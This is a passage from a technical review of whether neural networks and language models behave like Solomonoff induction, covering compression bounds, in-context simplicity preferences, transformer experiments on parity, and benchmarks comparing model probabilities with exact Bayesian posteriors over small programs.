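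But nothing in the proof is specific to neural networks. The same bound holds for polynomials with random coefficients, and Bushnaq doubts that these behave much like programs. Showing that learning over weights is nearly equivalent to learning over programs would require bounds in both directions. Bushnaq thinks it likely that a universal machine can match any network, up to a term for describing the architecture. The converse is that a network can match any program that runs within its limits, up to a fixed term for building a machine into its weights. This is probably false for some architectures and unproved for transformers, even those that write out intermediate steps.

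A machine can ignore unread bits on a tape, but spare weights in a network tend to interfere with the computation unless other weights switch them off. Bushnaq's constructions therefore have to fix more than one bit of the weights for each bit of program. If they had to fix three, each extra bit of program would divide the program's guaranteed share of the prior by eight instead of two.

Even a proof of the converse would leave several objections. Every Bayesian mixture has limited regret against the predictors it contains, whatever their prior weights, so a bound of this kind does not by itself show a preference for short programs. With real-valued parameters, the share of the box that works also keeps shrinking, because fitting more data requires more precision. According to singular learning theory, the resulting penalty grows as λ log₂ N, where λ, the learning coefficient, measures how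 quickly that share shrinks. With enough data, this term outweighs any fixed penalty for program length. A function with a long but error-tolerant implementation may also fill more of the box than one with a short but fragile implementation.

Another objection is that nobody trains networks this way. A comment on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, which presents the argument informally, says that updating a prior over weights is typically a completely different algorithm from gradient descent, because gradient descent searches locally. Suppose each label depends on whether a hidden subset of 100 input bits contains an even number of ones. Specifying the subset takes only 100 bits, and a Bayesian learner could identify it from little more than 100 random examples. Gradient descent usually fails on such a problem despite the rule's short description, because the average gradient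 is almost the same for every possible subset.

### Compressing trained networks

One way to measure the simplicity of a network trained by gradient descent is to count the bits needed to describe it. Storing the weights with fewer digits gives a poor estimate, because the file size grows with the number of weights even if the network has learned little. Prequential coding describes the training process instead. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a batch of data using the network's predictions, both train on that batch, and they continue with the next one. At the end the receiver has the data and the trained network. The length of the message is the sum of the losses on each batch when it was sent, so it includes all the randomness in the data, most of which the network never learns.

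Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to avoid paying for this randomness. A student network generates candidate batches from its own predictions. A teacher network, trained on real data, selects one of them by a rule that makes the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on that batch. The receiver can generate the same candidates from a shared random seed, so the sender only has to send the number of the selected candidate. If teacher and student agree, this number costs almost nothing. If their distributions differ by 3 bits, it takes about three bits plus a small overhead. For large batches the total is close to

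Σ_t KL(Q_t ‖ P_t),

where Q_t and P_t are the teacher's and student's distributions at step t, and KL is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from Q_t using P_t.

For transformers with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images, the code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude lower than with prequential coding. The number of bits needed to reach a fixed loss also fell as the number of parameters grew by two orders of magnitude. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks reduced it too, although this multiplied the number of parameters.

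Short codes matter because they limit overfitting. Suppose that a model has a code of L bits, that the training set has n independent examples, and that the loss on an example lies between 0 and Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data is at most

training loss + Δ √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With a code of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.06. Qiu and colleagues used a related bound for language models. When they trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code length per parameter fell steadily as model size increased, except among the smallest models, and the bound became tighter. When they repeated 100 million tokens of text many times, the code kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

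These results count against the idea that more parameters must mean a more complex function. They are weaker evidence that training favours short programs. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. Its length also leaves out the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, which the receiver must already have. The code is therefore short relative to a machine with all of this built in, and a larger network makes that machine more powerful and increases the computation it does. Qiu and colleagues accept that this extra computation explains part of the larger networks' advantage, and suggest that using more computation with small models might shorten their codes too. The experiment also did not test which of two functions a network would learn if both fit the data equally well. A network that had learned mostly to copy could also have a short code.

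### How averaging penalises a flexible hypothesis

Once training ends, a preference for simplicity can show up only in how the network uses its context. A Bayesian mixture can have one even if it gives simple and complex hypotheses equal prior weight. Take the string

1 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1

and treat the opening 1 as given. The other nine symbols are six ones and three zeros. Under a memoryless hypothesis, every symbol is a toss of the same coin with an unknown bias. Under a first-order Markov hypothesis, there is one unknown bias after a 1 and another after a 0. After a 1, the string has four ones and two zeros. After a 0, it has two ones and one zero.

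The best-fitting bias towards 1 is 2/3 in every case. With the best settings, both hypotheses give the nine symbols a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 1 in 308, so the Markov hypothesis gains nothing from its extra flexibility. But a Bayesian predictor does not know the best settings and has to average over all of them. With every bias equally likely in advance, the averages are

memoryless: 6! 3! / 10! = 1/840

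first-order Markov: (4! 2! / 7!) × (2! 1! / 4!) = 1/105 × 1/12 = 1/1,260.

If both hypotheses start with the same weight, the memoryless one ends up with 60% and the Markov one with 40%. The Markov hypothesis gets less weight because its prior is spread over pairs of biases, and in most of those pairs at least one bias fits the data badly. With 900 symbols in the same proportions, the odds in favour of the memoryless hypothesis rise to about 12 to 1.

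*In-Context Occam's Razor* gives a general approximation. For a chain with V symbols and a memory of k symbols, the log-probability of a string of length T is roughly

log₂ P(string | k) ≈ (log-probability at the best settings) − ½ V^k (V − 1) log₂ T.

A Markov chain over V symbols with a memory of k symbols has V^k (V − 1) free transition probabilities, and each adds about ½ log₂ T bits to the penalty for complexity, where T is the context length. With two symbols and a context of 300, the penalty is about 25 bits larger for a three-symbol memory than for a one-symbol memory. If the source does have a longer memory, the gain in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually outweighs this extra penalty.

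The penalty is for adjustable numbers rather than program length. It increases with the length of the string, whereas the prior weight of a program is fixed. The average also treats a bias of exactly 2/3 the same as a neighbouring value that takes a thousand digits to write down. A mixture over programs would give 2/3 far more weight, because a much shorter program can specify it.

### Choosing the simpler hypothesis in context

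The transformer in *In-Context Occam's Razor* was trained on a mixture of Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on either the previous one or the previous three. It used three-symbol statistics on new three-symbol chains but preferred one-symbol statistics on the simpler chains. That preference was clearest in short contexts, where the two sets of statistics give the most different predictions.

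In a control experiment, transformers trained only on three-symbol chains still used three-symbol statistics on strings from one-symbol chains. A one-symbol chain is a special case of a three-symbol chain, but random transition probabilities almost never produce it. The mixed training data had made this special case common. The preference for the simpler explanation therefore came from the training data, as one would expect of a network that learns a Bayesian mixture, and not from a general tendency of transformers towards the simplest sufficient rule.

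Given strings from two-symbol chains, which had not appeared in training, the network trained on the mixture avoided one-symbol statistics but did not clearly choose between two-symbol and three-symbol ones. On four-symbol chains, it used three-symbol statistics. LSTMs trained on the same mixture needed much more capacity than transformers to choose the right memory length.

Linear regression allows a sharper comparison because two rules can fit the examples perfectly. In one setting, each task had 20 weights, but in half of the tasks the last ten were zero. Given 10 to 19 examples from one of these simpler tasks, a solution using only the first ten weights and a solution using all twenty can both fit the labels exactly. The transformer's predictions were closer to those of the ten-weight solution. In a similar experiment, a transformer trained only on tasks that used all the weights showed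 no such preference.

The researchers also tested GPT-4, whose training data they did not control. Each prompt contained labelled strings of five to seven bits. The labels fitted two rules, one that copied the first bit and one that took the majority of three other bits. On a final string where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with the majority more often.

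Copying one bit takes a shorter program than taking a majority, but other differences between the rules could also explain the result. The copying rule uses fewer inputs, an attention head can carry it out in one step, and it always used the first position, which may stand out in a list. Rules that copy a single bit may also be more common in training text. A better test would vary the position of the copied bit and include short rules that depend on many inputs.

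### In-context learning as prequential coding

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, make a more general argument. In their version of prequential coding, the context takes the place of the training set. A sequence model reads i examples d₁ to d_i, in effect fits a model to them, and uses it to encode the next one. The total code length is

Σ_i −log₂ P(d_{i+1} | d₁ … d_i),

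which is the loss that next-token training minimises. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training produces a learner that balances fit against the complexity of what it infers from the context. A learner that infers needlessly complex models would predict badly after a few examples and pay for it in the sum.

To test this, they trained some transformers to predict the label of a new input and others to predict a label already in the context. The second task rewards a close fit to known examples but not generalisation. The transformer had to compress the context into a short vector before a separate network made the prediction, so that the networks trained on known labels couldn't just look up the answer. With few examples, the networks trained on new inputs generalised better. When a version of the model had to output a polynomial after 15 noisy examples, networks trained on known labels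 produced high-degree curves that followed the noise, while those trained on new inputs produced simpler curves. With many examples, both kinds of network did equally well.

The experiment shows that the standard objective discourages overfitting in context. But the identity between loss and prequential code length holds for every predictor, including a Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, which applies one fixed counting rule and does not compare programs. A small average code length means that a model learns quickly from examples of the kinds it trained on, and what counts as simple depends on those kinds.

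In some of the paper's experiments, real models fell short of this objective. One task came from the game Mastermind, in which a player infers a hidden code from scored guesses. The code had eight digits, each from 1 to 6, and the score gave the number of digits right in both value and position, and the number right in value regardless of position. With many examples, a small network trained from scratch on them by gradient descent predicted new scores better than the in-context learner did. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because an in-context learner has to fit the examples in one pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as necessary.

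Architecture also mattered, in ways the theory does not predict. An ordinary transformer did well on Mastermind, but the transformer that had to summarise its context and two versions of Mamba did poorly. On sequences from hidden Markov models, the Mamba networks did better than the ordinary transformer. All of these networks trained on the same kind of loss, so the loss alone does not determine how close a network gets to the shortest code.

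GPT-4 did worst of all. Even with a description of the game and worked examples in its prompt, it predicted the scores much worse than small transformers trained on the game. It also did worse than a baseline that only counted how often each score had appeared in the context. A mixture that gave this baseline substantial weight could not have done much worse than the baseline itself. GPT-4 is an old model, and the test used its immediate probabilities for the score, without letting it reason first. Still, its preference for the simpler rule on Boolean functions did not carry over to every unfamiliar task.

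### Rules, layers and sensitivity

One way to find out which kind of simplicity training favours is to look for a task that several programs solve on the training data but not elsewhere. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) developed ALTA, a programming language that makes such comparisons possible. A compiler turns each ALTA program into the weights of a transformer, whose attention heads fetch values from other positions and whose feedforward blocks apply rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that one to 1".

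They used it to study parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. One program moves along the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1. When reduced to the rules required for strings of up to 20 bits, it has 7 rules, but it takes 19 layers to process a string of 20 bits. Another program uses an attention head to count the 1s and then looks up in a table whether the count is even or odd. It has 31 rules because the table needs entries for each possible count, but it finishes in one layer.

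The two programs agree on all strings of up to 20 bits. Beyond that length, the table has no entry for strings with more than 20 ones, while the step-by-step program still works if it has enough layers. Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on inputs and outputs alone, with strings of up to 20 bits, and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The transformers could handle some longer strings, but not those with more ones than they had seen in training. Their behaviour therefore matched the table, which has 31 rules and one layer, rather than the step-by-step program, which has 7 rules and many layers.

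The networks failed even though they could represent the step-by-step program. When Shaw and colleagues fixed the attention weights and trained the feedforward blocks on the program's intermediate steps, the networks generalised to all the lengths tested. Gradient descent did not find this solution from inputs and outputs alone. Shaw and colleagues saw something similar on SCAN, a benchmark in which short commands such as "jump twice" must be translated into sequences of actions. An ALTA program solves all of SCAN but can need 512 layers. Transformers with up to 512 layers, trained only on the commands and actions, generalised poorly, and adding layers did not help.

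This comparison involves only two tasks, and matching behaviour does not prove that a network runs the program it resembles. The number of ALTA rules is also only one way to measure program length. In an ordinary programming language, a single instruction for the remainder after division by two could replace the 31-rule program's table. But Kolmogorov complexity does not take the number of layers into account. Leonid Levin's variant adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, but taking 19 steps instead of one would add only about four bits, which implies a much weaker preference for shallow computation than the networks appear to have.

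Another way to measure a function's simplicity is by its sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. This doesn't depend on how the function is computed. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2023) found that transformers with random weights are more likely than LSTMs with random weights to compute functions of low sensitivity. When trained on Boolean functions, both learned functions of low sensitivity first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

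Sensitivity and program length agree on many functions, which makes them easy to confuse, but they disagree completely about parity.

| Function of seven bits | Average sensitivity | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | Very short |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | Very short |
| Majority of three given bits | 1.5 | Short |
| Random table of outputs | About 3.5 | About as long as the table, 128 bits |
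| Parity of all seven bits | 7 | Short |

GPT-4's preference for the first bit over a majority of three fits both program length and sensitivity as measures of simplicity. Networks' difficulty with parity fits sensitivity, or a limit on layers, much better than program length.

Program length is a better measure of simplicity here if the programming language resembles a transformer. RASP, the language that inspired ALTA, builds programs from operations that attention and feedforward layers can perform. According to Shaw and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers tend to learn the simplest RASP program that fits their training data, if there is one. They used this idea to explain which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs, but they had to exclude some programs as hard to learn, including a parity program that adds up the ones and takes the remainder after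 dividing by two. Shaw and colleagues suggest a more principled criterion, which counts a program as minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change its output on some training example. Nothing in training favours learning a rule that never affects the training outputs. The full version of the counting program isn't minimal, because no training string uses its entries for larger counts.

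A preference for short RASP programs would be a preference for simplicity as measured by program length in one particular language. It would only loosely resemble the algorithmic account, because a RASP program without an outer loop runs for a fixed number of steps, while Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that run for any length of time. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another measure, the compressed size of Python code, to their small transformers, but had to adjust it to match what was easy for the networks.

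No experiment has yet isolated a preference for short programs in the general sense. Researchers have measured preferences for repetitive outputs, few adjustable parameters, few relevant inputs and few layers. These properties often go with short programs, so a transformer with such preferences would often predict as if it weighed programs by length. Where the measures conflict, as they do for parity, the evidence suggests that transformers prefer functions that can be computed in a few parallel steps over those with the shortest description.

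## Language models measured against exact Bayesian predictors

A more direct test of the algorithmic account is to compare the probabilities of a language model trained on text with those of a predictor that weights programs by length. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so researchers have used substitutes. They have sampled the output of random programs, enumerated all the very short programs for a small machine, and checked for properties that a Bayesian mixture must have.

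### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist spent a week testing whether language models could predict the output of random programs without being trained to do so. If they could not, the claim that they approximate Solomonoff induction would look baseless. The researcher adapted the program sampler of Grau-Moya and colleagues to print bits, drew 10,000 strings from it, and gave them to several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 models (2019) as zeros and ones separated by commas. The researcher ignored the models' probabilities for all other tokens and rescaled those for 0 and 1 to sum to one.

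All the GPT-2 models had a much lower loss than Markov models fitted to another 10,000 strings, and a longer memory hardly helped the Markov models. A transformer trained on the sampler's output did best, but only by a small margin. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they seemed slightly better on long strings.

The small margin may be due as much to the specially trained transformer as to GPT-2. The transformer had trained for 52,000 steps, about a tenth as many as Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks, although its loss had almost stopped falling. Most of the strings were also short, so the totals depended mainly on the first few symbols. The researcher concluded that GPT-2 might be approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that works reasonably well on such strings.

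Copying is an obvious alternative explanation. Nearly all the random programs used by Grau-Moya and colleagues printed regular patterns. A model that finds a repeating block and copies it will predict most of this output well. A Markov model with a short memory does worse on long blocks, because the last few symbols may not identify the current position in the block. The result is therefore consistent with the algorithmic account, but pattern matching would produce much the same result.

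### An exact posterior over small programs

Ozelim and Zenil enumerated programs instead of sampling them. Their machine has a tape of 128 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and five instructions. Two of these move the machine's head left or right, one flips the bit under the head, and two open and close a loop that repeats while the current bit is 1. The input is on the tape at the start, and the output is the stretch of tape that the head has visited by the end. There are 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, and the researchers ran them all, for at most 1,024 steps each. A program with L instructions costs

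⌈(L + 1) log₂ 6⌉ bits,

because each position holds one of the five instructions or a stop sign. Each bit halves the program's weight. After some examples of inputs and outputs, the exact probability of an output s for a new input is

(weight of the programs that fit the examples and output s) / (weight of all the programs that fit the examples).

Suppose the only example shows the input 1 becoming 0, and the new input is 0. The program "flip" fits the example and turns 0 into 1. The program "open a loop, flip, close the loop" also fits, but it leaves a 0 unchanged. These programs take 6 and 11 bits to encode, so "flip" has 32 times the weight. If they were the only two programs, the probability that 0 becomes 1 would be 32/33, or about 0.97. The full calculation sums over every program that fits. In the tests on language models, it also gave less weight to programs that run longer. The machine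 tends to output zeros, so Ozelim and Zenil averaged it with a mirror image in which 0 and 1 swap roles.

The language models had two kinds of task. In induction, a model saw up to eight input-output pairs and had to predict the output for another input. In continuation, it saw a program's output one bit at a time and gave probabilities that the next symbol would be a 0, a 1 or the end of the string. The induction tasks came from programs of at most six instructions, and the posterior for them included only programs within that limit. Recomputing the posterior with all programs of up to 13 instructions changed it by only 0.028 bits on average.

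### The score and its anchors

Ozelim and Zenil measured the distance between a model's distribution p and the exact posterior q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no possible outcome in common. To make the distances easier to read, the researchers converted them to a scale with three fixed points. The worst possible predictor scores 0, a predictor that presses keys at random scores ½, and the exact posterior scores 1. If D is the model's average distance, D_U that of the random keystrokes and D_W the worst possible, the score is

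½ + ½ (D_U − D) / D_U if D ≤ D_U, and ½ (D_W − D) / (D_W − D_U) otherwise.

For example, suppose the random keystrokes are 0.2 bits from the posterior and the worst predictor is 0.8 bits away. A model 0.1 bits away scores 0.75, and a model 0.5 bits away scores 0.25. The final score is the average of the induction and continuation scores.

A model that scores below ½ is further from the exact posterior than the random typist is, but it may still have inferred something. The typist presses 0, 1 or "end" with equal probability, so a string of n bits has probability (1/3)^(n+1). This favours short strings, as the exact posterior does. Ozelim and Zenil point out that the typist is itself a mixture over programs, for a machine that can print symbols but has no loops.

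### High accuracy, distant probabilities

The panel had 105 configurations, counting a model again when it ran at a different numerical precision or through a different service. Only 81 configurations, of 46 models, returned the probabilities needed for the score. The best models gave the right output for 92% of the induction tasks after eight examples, but 78 of the 81 configurations scored below ½. The other three, all versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, scored almost exactly ½.

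The table places a few models among simpler predictors. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimators count only symbols that have already appeared in the prompt.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov, no context | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 0.43 |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov, last symbol | 0.45 |
| Random keystrokes | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.51 |
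| One fixed table of output frequencies | 0.60 |
| Exact posteriors averaged over tasks | 0.73 |
| Exact posterior | 1 |

The fixed table and the averaged posteriors beat every language model, although neither depends on the individual task. Ozelim and Zenil built both from the exact posteriors, which makes the result weaker evidence against the language models. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimators were not built from the posteriors, and they scored about as well as many of the language models. On continuation, their average distances from the posterior were 0.38 bits without context and 0.29 bits with the last symbol as context. The language models' average distance ranged from 0.29 to 0.50 bits, depending on the position in the string.

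Ozelim and Zenil conclude that the models' probabilities resemble those of a Markov source or a machine without loops more than those of a machine with loops. The equal distances only partly support this conclusion, because two predictors can be equally far from the posterior and still disagree with each other. A model's score therefore cannot show that it was counting symbols. Measuring the distance directly between the transformer and each n-gram model, as Akyürek and colleagues did for their random automata, would be more informative.

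In 69 of the 81 configurations, the model's probabilities were further from the posterior after one example than after none. More examples then brought them closer. With at least seven examples, 25 configurations scored above ½ on induction, compared with one when results for every number of examples were included. The average with at least seven examples was still 0.49, and it was based on few tasks because the examples had usually determined the answer by then.

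### Copied outputs and lost answers

The wrong answers give more direct evidence of what the models were doing. In the 42 complete configurations run through companies' services, 41% of wrong answers exactly copied an output shown in the examples, and 70% did after eight examples. The models copied the most recent example more often than earlier ones. Of these wrong answers, 46% had the wrong length. Only 2.8% of the wrong answers were the one that the exact posterior ranked highest, so a preference for the simplest explanation accounts for few of the errors.

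These percentages describe only errors, which were few for the best models. A model that infers most rules correctly and copies when it fails would also have a high share of copied errors. Still, the models got 68% of tasks right when the answer matched the most common output in the examples, compared with 59% of the others. The number of examples the exact posterior needed, the program's length and the answer's prior weight together explained only 13% of the variation in difficulty. Copying therefore seems to have helped with some correct answers too.

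The models also sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing another example. Across 98 configurations, this happened 6,545 times, against 13,702 switches from wrong to right, or about one loss for every two gains. The exact posterior had 46 losses and 406 gains, or about one loss for every nine gains.

A Bayesian predictor can switch from a right answer to a wrong one even when it updates correctly. Suppose three programs fit the examples so far. The true program has 20% of the weight, program A has 35% and agrees with it on the query, and program B has 45% and disagrees. The right answer leads by 55 to 45. If the next example rules out program A, program B leads the true program by 45 to 20, so the predictor switches to the wrong answer. It returns to the right answer once an example rules out program B.

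The exact posterior lost correct answers only at the first or second example, and always recovered them with later examples. The language model configurations were wrong after eight examples on 24% of the tasks they had solved at some earlier point. The task selection exaggerates this contrast, because Ozelim and Zenil kept only tasks on which the exact posterior reaches the right answer by the last example. A Bayesian predictor with another prior would not be guaranteed to do so. But accurate language models lost correct answers as often as inaccurate ones, so it is hard to attribute the losses to weak models alone.

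### What else moves the score

The researchers told the models that one fixed program had produced the data, but not which machine it ran on, how they weighted programs or how they chose the tasks. Given the word "program", a language model may reasonably assign high probability to something like a Python script that reverses a string. A low score could therefore come from poor updating on the examples or from a sensible prior that differs from the researchers'. Ozelim and Zenil accept this and propose a further experiment in which the prompt describes the machine, the prior and the selection of tasks. They had tried other wordings and formats with five models, but none of those prompts included this information.

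The selection of tasks matters even more for continuation. Random programs mostly output short, simple strings, so the researchers chose equal numbers of strings at each length from three to eight bits, divided equally among three levels of complexity within each length. The exact posterior does not account for this selection. Its average loss on the chosen strings was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for random keystrokes. Of the 80 configurations that completed this task, 39 predicted the symbols better than the exact posterior. The score therefore measures agreement with a particular prior, and on these strings a model could predict better by departing from that prior.

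This also resolves an apparent conflict with the GPT-2 experiment. GPT-2 did well on strings drawn directly from a sampler, most of them presumably repetitive, while the newer models did badly on a set chosen to include many strings the sampler would rarely produce.

Each prediction can be split into two parts: whether the string ends here and, if not, whether the next bit is 0 or 1. The first part accounted for 89% of the distance on continuation. Every chosen string had at least three bits, but both the exact posterior and the models gave substantial probability to earlier ends. The posterior gave an average probability of 0.82 to an end after two bits. The median model gave 0.44 to an end before the first bit, where the posterior gave zero. Ozelim and Zenil suspect that training for chat, where a reply must end with a special token, affects these probabilities, but they did not test this.

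The end symbol was a full stop. Replacing it with an x changed the distance by up to 0.24 bits in four of the five models tested, more than the distance between the posterior and random keystrokes. A faulty test can also produce a better score. When some models were served with the wrong chat template, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 11%, but their scores improved because the returned probabilities were uniform.

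The main result still holds, though it is weaker, when the end symbol is excluded and only the choice between 0 and 1 is counted. On this measure, 69 of 80 configurations were further from the posterior than random keystrokes were, with an average distance of 0.121 bits compared with 0.057 for the keystrokes. The induction score doesn't use the end symbol either, and 80 of 81 configurations scored below its midpoint.

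Ranking the models by the full continuation distance gave a very different order from ranking them by the bits alone, with a rank correlation of only 0.18. Several findings depend on the full-distance ranking. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy by 30 percentage points but the score by only 0.04. Training the Ministral-3 14B model to follow instructions lowered its score from 0.47 to 0.39, and GPT-4o from May 2024 scored higher than all the later proprietary OpenAI models that returned probabilities. These findings may reflect when models expect a string to stop.

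The models also had to respond without reasoning at length, because companies that reveal probabilities do so only in that mode. The scores therefore apply to a model's immediate predictions, and a model that first wrote out and tested candidate rules might predict quite differently.

### Why a mixture can trail its own component by only 3.32 bits

Zenil and colleagues avoided the end symbol and based their test on the limit on regret that every Bayesian mixture obeys, so they did not require agreement with one particular posterior. Their reference mixture gives a Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator a weight of 0.10 and divides the rest among 177,591 deterministic rules that generate strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some rules repeat one digit or a block of up to five digits, and others compute each digit from the previous one or two. A rule that repeats 01 has a code length of 6.17 bits, while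 one that uses the previous two digits has a code length of 20.43 bits and a correspondingly tiny weight.

Because the mixture gives every string at least a tenth of the estimator's probability, it needs at most log₂ 10 (about 3.32) more bits than the estimator for a string of any length. The gap comes closest to this limit when the digits are random, because they soon contradict every rule. The mixture has then lost the 90% of its weight that was on the rules, but it predicts exactly as the estimator does from then on, so the gap stops growing. The largest gap that Zenil and colleagues measured for this mixture was 3.316 bits.

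They then tested 26 language-model checkpoints from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Each model read the strings as bare digits, and the researchers rescaled its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 to sum to one. After 24 digits, every checkpoint exceeded the limit on its worst string. The best checkpoint, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, trailed the estimator by 4.5 bits. The median checkpoint trailed it by 36.5 bits and the worst by 128 bits.

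A uniform predictor, which always gives each digit a probability of one third, has a total log loss of 38.0 bits on 24 digits. The estimator's loss is lowest on a string of 24 identical digits, where it is log₂ 49, or 5.6 bits, if the estimator adds one half to the count of each of the three digits. The uniform predictor's loss can therefore exceed the estimator's by at most 32.4 bits. More than half of the language models exceeded the estimator's loss by more than that on some string, which can happen only if they gave low probabilities to digits that then occurred. This would happen if a model inferred a pattern from random digits and gave a high probability to its continuing.

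A shortfall at one length cannot refute a Bayesian account, because a mixture that gives the estimator less weight has a higher limit on its shortfall. To test the account, we need to know whether the shortfall stops growing as the sequence gets longer. Zenil and colleagues extended the test to 256 digits for the three checkpoints closest to the limit and for three others. The table gives the range for the three closest checkpoints between the 96th and the 256th digit.

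| Checkpoint | Bits behind the estimator |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 6.7 to 8.3 |
| Qwen3 base, 30 billion | 7.2 to 7.7 |
| Ministral-3 base, 14 billion | 12.0 to 13.1 |

These shortfalls look stable, as they would for Bayesian mixtures that give the estimator a weight of between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. In the other three checkpoints, the shortfall kept growing, roughly in proportion to n^0.26 to n^0.59 for n digits, so doubling the length of the string made it 1.2 to 1.5 times as large. The worst shortfall of the predictor that learns nothing would grow much faster, reaching almost 400 bits at 256 digits. However, the shortfall of a Bayesian mixture that contained the estimator would eventually stop growing.

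### What the 3.32-bit test can establish

The figure of 3.32 comes entirely from the weight of 0.10 that the researchers chose. Solomonoff's predictor also contains the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, but with a weight that depends on the length of a program for it. If that program took 40 bits on some machine, Solomonoff's predictor could trail the estimator by about 40 bits without violating its guarantee. The median language model's shortfall of 36.5 bits would be within that limit. A shortfall that grew forever would be decisive because it would exceed any fixed limit, but a test on 256 digits cannot establish such growth.

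The test also provides little evidence about whether a model prefers short programs. Without the estimator, a mixture over the 177,591 rules would give a string of random digits zero probability, and so an infinite loss, even though it weights every rule by its length. Zenil and colleagues report that a network trained only on strings from these rules, and therefore not on random digits, trailed the estimator by 112.4 bits and was still losing 5.1 bits per digit. Trailing the estimator shows that a predictor doesn't limit its loss on data without structure. A universal predictor should limit that loss, but a predictor that weights a narrower set of programs need not.

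In a separate test, no weighting of the rules could produce the model's probabilities in 80 of 91 cases. In the other 11, repeated readings of the same prompt varied too much for a clear result. But the rules are deterministic and cover only simple patterns, so any model that allows for other continuations, as a language model should, will fail this test.

The results also depended on how the researchers read the probabilities. Rescaling discards whatever probability a model assigns to other tokens, up to 83% for one checkpoint. The three checkpoints whose shortfall stabilised also assigned the most probability to other tokens, so their apparent stability may partly reflect the rescaling. Zenil and colleagues also measured how steeply a model's loss rose with the length of the rule behind a string, on a scale where 0 matches the program-weighted mixture and 1 matches the estimator. Putting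 a space after each digit changed the result for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 2.47 to −1.74. Without the spaces, results moved towards the mixture as model size increased in one family and away from it in another, so the researchers claim no effect of size.

The two studies differ on the effect of training after the initial phase on text. In the benchmark of Ozelim and Zenil, instruction training moved Ministral-3 and Qwen3 away from the exact posterior. On the scale just described, the Ministral-3 versions stayed between 0.06 and 0.11 and the Qwen3 versions between 0.14 and 0.20. The studies measure different things, and only the first includes the end of the string, where instruction training is most likely to change a model's behaviour. The disagreement is another reason to doubt that instruction training makes a model's inferences less algorithmic.

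Ozelim and Zenil co-wrote both 2026 preprints, and the full protocol for the 26 checkpoints is in a companion paper by the same group. The group also develops methods that estimate algorithmic probability by enumerating programs, and recommends them as a remedy for the weaknesses it reports. This is no reason to dismiss the measurements, since the researchers disclose most of the problems described here and have published or promised the data and code. But the two studies share assumptions about how to read a language model's probabilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

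### The martingale test

Another approach needs no list of programs. When the order of the data carries no information, as with tosses of a single coin, a Bayesian predictor's current probability of heads must equal the average of the probabilities it would give after the next toss, weighted by the probability it now assigns to each result. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale and has no expected drift.

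The coin predictor with a uniform prior passes. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The weighted average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3.

Falck, Wang and Holmes turned this property into statistical tests for language models in 2024. They found violations in models of that time, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Researchers can use the tests without knowing a model's prior, because every prior over coins leads to the same requirement.

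The martingale property requires the predictor to treat the order of the data as irrelevant, but a Bayesian predictor may be right to use that order. After the same ten symbols, 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1, a mixture might give equal weight to the coin predictor and to a program that repeats 110. The mixture's probability of a 1 as the next symbol is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or 0.83. The program predicts a 0 for the symbol after that, so the probability of a 1 there is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2/3, or 0.33. This expected fall from 0.83 to 0.33 violates the martingale property, although the mixture follows Bayes' rule exactly.

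Solomonoff's predictor gives weight to many programs in which order matters, so it would fail the test in the same way. There is even more reason to expect order to affect a language model's predictions, because order is essential to text and a transformer receives information about each symbol's position. The violations therefore count against the view that these models treat a list of coin tosses as a Bayesian statistician would, but they do not refute the broader view that a model is a mixture over order-dependent processes. Defenders of that broader view would still have to explain why long sequences of ordinary tosses had not ruled out most of those processes. Passing the test would not have favoured the algorithmic account either, because a predictor that only counts heads passes it perfectly.

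### Conclusions that survive another prior

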